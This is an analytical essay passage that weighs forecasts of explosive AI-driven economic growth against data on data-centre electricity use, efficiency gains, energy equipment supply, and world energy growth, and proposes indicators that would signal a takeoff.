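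Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) bears more directly on whether explosive growth and constant energy growth could coexist, because it assumes AGI has arrived. By 22 February 2025, 19 people had answered. Their numbers make sense if read as terawatt-hours a year, so they can be compared with the 182,000 the world used in 2025. The last column of the table assumes AGI arrives in 2033 and energy use grows by 1.3% a year until then.

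| Forecast | Energy use (terawatt-hours) | Compared with 2025 | Growth per year after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 232,000 | 1.3 times | 3% |
| Median | 425,000 | 2.3 times | 16% |
| Upper quartile | 1,650,000 | 9 times | 52% |

On these assumptions, the forecasters gave roughly a one in four chance that energy growth would stay constant for the first five years after AGI, and a chance of more than one in four that energy use would grow by over 30% a year. If AGI arrives later, the implied growth rates would be somewhat lower. The median of 16% is within the 13 to 17% a year that the past relationship between output and energy use would imply during explosive growth. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the question was not about economic growth and 19 volunteers are too few for a reliable forecast. Both Metaculus forecasts predate the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026,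 so Metaculus users may well give different answers now.

### The assumptions that separate the forecasts

Forecasters who agree about AI can still disagree greatly about energy if they differ on any of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Effect on output growth | Effect on energy growth | Explosive growth with constant energy growth becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do all physical work | Much faster | Much faster | Less likely |
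| Firms can easily replace energy with other inputs | Faster when energy is scarce | Slower | More likely |
| An automated economy can double its energy supply in four to five years | Faster | Faster | Less likely |
| Most countries restrict new power plants | Slower | Slower | Less likely, unless energy productivity is already rising very fast |
| Most additional output is software and services | Faster, if people keep valuing it | Slower | More likely |

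These assumptions also affect one another. If robots can do all physical work, firms and governments will probably want many more factories, houses and weapons, so physical goods will make up more of the additional output. Cheap robots would also speed up the construction of power plants. Someone who expects explosive economic growth while energy use grows at a constant rate must therefore assume that robots will lag well behind AI software. They could plausibly lag for a few years, but a lag of several decades is harder to defend, because companies would have strong commercial reasons to put AI researchers as capable as those in *AI 2027* to work on robots.

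## What current energy data say about a coming acceleration

Nobody can yet measure how much energy an automated economy would use, but today's AI does show up in energy statistics. Its electricity use is growing far faster than the world's total energy use, though it is still so small that it barely affects the total. An acceleration might show up earlier in orders for chips, turbines and transformers than in either of these figures.

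### The electricity that data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects those centres to triple their use by 2030 and to account for about three-quarters of the growth in electricity use by all data centres. Those projections imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 175 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little over a third of the total. Some estimates of AI's energy use are too high because they include every data centre. Nachtrieb and Smith, for example, attribute 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 to AI, which is the IEA's figure for data centres of all kinds.

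Data centres' electricity use rose by 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 and then by 10% a year, according to an IEA analysis republished by REGlobal. In the five years to 2024, it rose by 12% a year. Growth was slow at first partly because companies were moving their computing from inefficient server rooms into large shared facilities. Once most had moved, that saving was largely used up, and the number of servers was also growing twice as fast as before.

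In the United States, data centres accounted for half of all growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) gives about the same share for the rest of the decade. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. At that share, data centres would contribute about one percentage point of the annual growth.

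The power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has grown faster still, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 130% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. In November 2026 the largest was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), although such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4.

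The record for the largest data centre is a poor guide to total energy use, because companies can set one by putting more of their chips in one place. New Carlisle's computers would use about 9 terawatt-hours a year at full power, or 0.005% of the world's energy. The record may also grow more slowly. The largest site now under construction, a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If nobody builds a larger one by then, the record will have taken about 16 months to double.

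The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in the two years to September 2026 and would reach about 50 if companies finished them all, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Capacity overstates electricity use, however. TechRadar puts the worldwide capacity of all data centres at 120 gigawatts, but they use 485 terawatt-hours a year, an average of only 55 gigawatts.

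### Projections to 2030, and how earlier ones fared

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises this to 1,000 in its stated policies scenario, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Data centres' total use would then grow by 14 to 16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025. A tripling of AI-focused use by 2030 means growth of about 25% a year, half the latest rate. The IEA expects this slowdown mainly because chip packaging, memory and power equipment are scarce and will probably remain so for several years.

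Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) projects that AI data centres in the United States will reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if present trends continue. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. The IEA's forecast is lower, with about 90 gigawatts of AI capacity added worldwide by 2030. The two forecasts differ mostly on whether shortages will slow the trend.

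Past projections have been both too high and too low. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of America's electricity might power the digital economy within a decade, but in 2010 the country's data centres used about 2%. In January 2024 the IEA thought that data centres and cryptocurrency together might use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026, but actual use now looks likely to fall far short of the upper end.

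The IEA's projections have since been steadier. In April 2025 it projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, almost the same as its projection a year later, and it says growth in 2025 matched its expectations. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that data centres could use up to 4.4% of the world's electricity by 2035 in the agency's higher scenario. The IEA now thinks very fast growth is less likely before 2030 because of the shortages, but sees more potential for it afterwards.

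Google's electricity use rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth*. That is about 24% a year, even though Google also reported better energy efficiency. The increase already exceeds the highest growth that the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao considered in a 2023 paper.

### Why the world total hides this growth

Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity but only about 0.3% of its energy. Their contribution to world energy growth depends on both that share and their own growth rate:

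percentage points added = data centres' growth rate × their share of world energy use

World energy use rose by roughly 2,300 terawatt-hours in 2025. Data centres accounted for 70 of these, adding about 0.04 percentage points to the growth rate. If their energy use reaches 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, they will add an average of only 0.06 points a year.

The next table shows how long data centres, starting from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, would take to add one percentage point to annual growth in energy use if all other use grew by 1.3% a year.

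| Growth in data centres' electricity use | Years until they add one point | Their electricity use by then |
|---|---|---|
| 17% a year (all data centres in 2025) | 22 | 15,000 TWh |
| 50% a year (AI-focused sites in 2025) | 5 | 4,000 TWh |
| 100% a year | 2 | 1,900 TWh |

World energy growth would pass 3%, the top of the range for constant energy growth, after about 26, 7 and 3 years respectively. The 7 years in the middle row is somewhat too short, because only AI-focused sites grew by 50%. If they alone kept up that rate, they would take about eight years to add a percentage point to world energy growth.

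These figures count only electricity. A gas plant that burns two units of fuel for each unit of electricity doubles the effect on primary energy, which would shorten the times in the table to about 17 years, three and a half years and one year. Many new American data centres will run on gas, so the effect on primary energy may appear sooner than the table indicates.

Weather, recessions and wars change world energy use by much more than data centres do. Growth fell from about 2% in 2024 to 1.3% in 2025, a drop almost twenty times as large as data centres' whole contribution. The IEA expects no growth in 2026 because of the war in the Gulf, even though data centres are using more electricity than ever. An analyst who saw only the total could not tell that an AI boom was under way.

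### Whether efficiency could hold demand down

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI industry to GCAM, a model of energy, land use and the economy that researchers use for long-run climate scenarios. The group works at KAIST, a South Korean university, and applied the model to the United States. It calculates AI's electricity use as

electricity = amount of computing × energy per operation

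In the baseline, energy per operation stays constant and a 1% rise in income raises demand for computing by 2.5%. Under these assumptions, American AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, around a tenth of the country's electricity.

Kim and colleagues then tested two paths for efficiency, measured as computing per unit of energy. On the slow path, efficiency rises by 180% per decade, or about 11% a year, and electricity use ends up moderately below the baseline. On the rapid path, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or 34% a year. Electricity use then falls so low that they call the result implausible and treat it only as a stress test.

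The rapid scenario fails because the model ties demand for computing to income. If incomes grow by 2% a year, demand for computing grows by about 5%, far less than the 34% annual gain in efficiency. Actual demand has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more efficient each year. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 on hardware that much more efficient, they did about twice as much computing, while world output grew by 3%. People are using more AI mainly because it is new and improving, which an income elasticity of 2.5 cannot capture.

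The model is more informative about an economy that is already growing explosively. If income grows by 30% a year and the elasticity is 2.5, demand for computing grows by 93% a year. Electricity use would then grow by 43% a year with rapid efficiency gains and by 74% with slow ones. This scenario is far outside the conditions that Kim and colleagues studied, and their model treats income as given, so AI cannot speed up growth in the model. Still, efficiency would have to improve about twice as fast as it ever has over long periods to keep AI's electricity use flat in such an economy.

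Higher electricity prices would do little to restrain demand. When the team varied the price elasticity of demand for computing (how strongly demand responds to price) from −0.2 to −1.2, electricity use changed by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased electricity use by about 150% by mid-century.

Energy per task has fallen much faster than energy per operation, because better software needs fewer operations. The IEA estimates that energy per task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy. If all the world's ordinary internet searches became simple AI text queries, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But video generation, long chains of reasoning and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. A shift to tasks that use a thousand times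 the energy would cancel three years of tenfold annual gains.

So far, demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for power use has doubled every ten. This implies that efficiency improved by around 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate for hardware, yet power use still more than doubled each year. A slowdown in the growth of AI's electricity use could therefore mean either that efficiency had caught up or that people wanted less computing, and data on the amount of computing would be needed to tell which.

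### Orders, construction and grid limits

Developers have to order equipment years before it produces energy, so a coming acceleration should appear in orders and construction before it appears in energy use.

The world added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, three-quarters of it solar. Solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours, the largest one-year increase from any source, excluding recoveries from crises. Battery additions grew by around 40% to almost 110 gigawatts, more than the gas capacity added in any single year. Construction also began on over 12 gigawatts of nuclear power.

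These numbers are large for the electricity industry but small for an economy growing explosively. The extra solar output equalled 0.3% of the world's energy use. The past relationship between energy use and economic output implies that energy use would grow by 13% a year, at the low end, during explosive growth. Suppliers would then have to add about 24,000 terawatt-hours in the first year. Even if each unit of solar electricity replaced three units of fuel, meeting that demand with solar would take 13 times the 2025 increase in solar output. If the yearly increase itself grew by 40% a year, as battery additions did, it would take almost eight years to become that large.

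The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will not accelerate but will keep rising by a little over 600 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, about as much as it rose in 2025.

At the end of 2024, factories could make well over 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, so installations might almost double before anyone needed a new panel factory. Chinese firms built many of the idle factories in a race for market share that left the industry with heavy losses, so the spare capacity is not evidence of a coming boom. But it would let the solar industry respond within a year or two if demand for energy surged, although connecting the panels to users would be harder than making them.

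Gas turbines are much scarcer. Orders rose 70% in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter account of the agency's findings, reports waits of five years for turbines, two to three years for transformers and one to two years for advanced memory chips. Turbine makers still plan only modest expansions of their factories and few new ones. They have reason to be careful, because an American boom in gas plants around 2000 ended abruptly and left them with far too much capacity.

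Their caution is also evidence, since firms that firmly expected explosive growth would be building factories as fast as they could. Investors seem to agree. The IEA examined share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not lifted the energy sector as a whole, though the link was closer for makers of turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy start-ups. Investors therefore appear to expect a profitable shortage of certain machines, but no general surge in energy demand. They could be wrong, and probably few have studied how full automation would affect energy markets.

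Announced projects are much weaker evidence than construction. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August 2026 developers had plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants for American data centres, almost as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. Building all of these plants and running them continuously at 50% efficiency would raise the world's energy use by about 1.7%, a noticeable one-time increase spread over several years. But of the 70 gigawatts of power plants that developers have proposed to build on site at data centres, only 5.6 are under construction. The IEA expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

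On-site plants are popular because grids cannot connect customers quickly enough. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those grids deliver at peak, according to Asianet Newsable. The IEA says some of them will never be built, and developers often apply in several places for a single project. Epoch AI (2025) finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, while a new transmission line usually takes much longer. On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the IEA calculates that powering a data centre reliably with gas takes 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand.

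Ostrovsky is more optimistic about supply. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days by installing gas turbines. He also cites an estimate that the American grid could handle 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, mostly at peak hours. These methods could keep AI growing for several years, but they rely mainly on spare capacity and existing equipment that can be bought quickly, and a 13% rise in world energy use would exhaust both almost at once.

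Long queues show that demand has outgrown what suppliers expected, which would happen before explosive growth but also in any ordinary investment boom. Data centres attracted 565 billion dollars of investment in 2025, and the *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects another 4 trillion by 2030. Axios compares the spending with earlier booms in canals, railways and the internet, which began years before anyone knew whether they would be profitable. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Axios that the AI boom could slow if investment keeps outpacing demand, though he did not rule out the industry's more optimistic view.

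### What the data would look like before a takeoff

The table gives a rough judgement of what energy data would look like today if explosive growth were 3, 10 or 30 years away, or were never coming.

| Explosive growth begins | World energy growth | AI's electricity use | Energy equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 1–3% | Doubling every year or faster, unless better software does most of the work | Many new factories under construction |
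| In 10 years | 1–2% | Growing fast, perhaps with interruptions | Long queues and some new factories |
| In 30 years | 1–2% | Growing at almost any rate | Ordinary growth, perhaps with booms and busts |
| Never | 1–2% | Growing at almost any rate | Ordinary growth, perhaps with booms and busts |
| *Observed in 2025–26* | *1.3%* | *Up 50% in AI-focused data centres* | *Long queues, modest expansion* |

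World energy growth of 1.3% fits every row, so it hardly helps to choose between them. Bayes' rule states how much an observation should change a belief:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the belief is true / chance if it is false)

A forecaster might give explosive growth within three years a 10% chance. If that growth is coming, they might consider energy growth between 1 and 2% now to be 75% likely, because some early signs might already have raised total energy use. If it is not coming, they might put the likelihood at 90%. Seeing energy growth of 1.3% should then lower their forecast from 10% to about 8.5%. For explosive growth in 10 or 30 years, the two likelihoods are almost identical, so the forecast should not change.

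AI's own electricity use is better evidence. If 50% growth in that use were twice as likely when explosive growth is less than ten years away as when it isn't, someone who had given explosive growth that soon a 20% chance should raise it to 33%. Both examples depend on guesses about how likely the data were in each case, and a sceptic who remembers the internet boom might reasonably put the ratio for AI much closer to one.

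The supply data count most strongly against the forecast of an industrial explosion by about 2029. For energy use to grow by 13% a year, suppliers would have to add ten times as much energy each year as they did in 2025, and turbine makers are already selling machines for delivery after 2030. There would not be enough equipment unless automated factories came first and quickly built the rest. Binder's estimate that even an automated economy would take four to five years to double its energy supply also counts against the forecast.

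None of this rules out very fast growth in software and other mental work by 2029. Such growth could begin with the chips and power stations that companies have already ordered, and it would have little effect on world energy statistics at first.

Current energy data are uninformative about whether growth will accelerate later, mainly because AI has automated little physical work so far. Today's AI mostly produces text, software and images. Factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, roughly as many as in each of the two previous years, according to the International Federation of Robotics. We should therefore expect constant energy growth now, whether or not full automation later makes energy use explode.

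The IEA has estimated how AI's wider economic effects would change energy use. It modelled how much AI might raise productivity in each kind of task, and found that the resulting economic growth would make world energy demand 1 to 4% higher in 2035 than it would be without AI. That is about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of extra demand growth a year. The effect is small because the gains fall mainly on knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, which need little energy for each dollar of output. The IEA also estimates that wider use of existing AI applications could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 2% of today's energy demand, which might cancel much of the increase. Both estimates assume that AI helps people at work, so they cannot apply to an economy in which robots replace people and build more robots.

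### Which figures would change first

If an industrial explosion were coming, companies would probably spend more on chips and equipment first, and AI's electricity use would follow within a year or two. Robot installations and orders for machine tools, steel and copper would rise next, as firms began to automate physical work. World electricity use would rise after that, and total energy use last. The readings below would be reasonable thresholds, though nobody has tested them against a real takeoff.

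| Measure | Latest figure | Evidence for a coming takeoff | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in AI-focused data centres | Up 50% in 2025 | Still growing by 50% or more in 2028 | Growth below 25% while chips and power are easy to buy |
| Turbine and transformer factories | Modest expansion | Many new plants, on several continents | Cancelled orders and falling prices |
| Yearly increase in solar output | 600 TWh in 2025 | Over 1,200 TWh by 2028 | Still about 600 TWh in 2030 |
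| Industrial robots installed | About 540,000 in 2024 | Doubling every year or two | Little change although AI can control robots well |
| World energy use | Up 1.3% in 2025 | Growth above 3% for several years, outside recoveries | Growth of 1–2% years after robots become cheap and capable |

The measure in the first row would distinguish between the forecasts fairly soon. If AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year and the others by 4%, data centres would use about 1,700 terawatt-hours in 2030, well above the IEA's forecast of 1,000. Even that would not prove explosive growth was near, because AI could become an enormous industry without automating the rest of the economy. Rapid growth in both robots and AI's electricity use would be much stronger evidence than rapid growth in either alone.

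A slowdown in the first row would be harder to interpret, since it could come from a shortage of power or a shortage of customers. If electricity growth slowed while turbines, chips and grid connections became more expensive, limited supply would probably be the cause, and demand might surge again once new factories opened. Falling prices and half-empty data centres would suggest that people wanted less AI than investors had expected.

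Electricity prices are a less reliable guide. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame poor forecasts by the regional grid operator. Ostrovsky notes that Texas has also had a lot of new data-centre demand, but that its prices rose only about as much as the national average.

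If economic growth became explosive while energy use kept growing at the same rate, output per unit of energy would have to rise by about 28% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2025. Data on robots and turbines might look normal. The first good evidence of this kind of growth would be output per unit of energy rising by more than 5% a year for several years without a fuel crisis.
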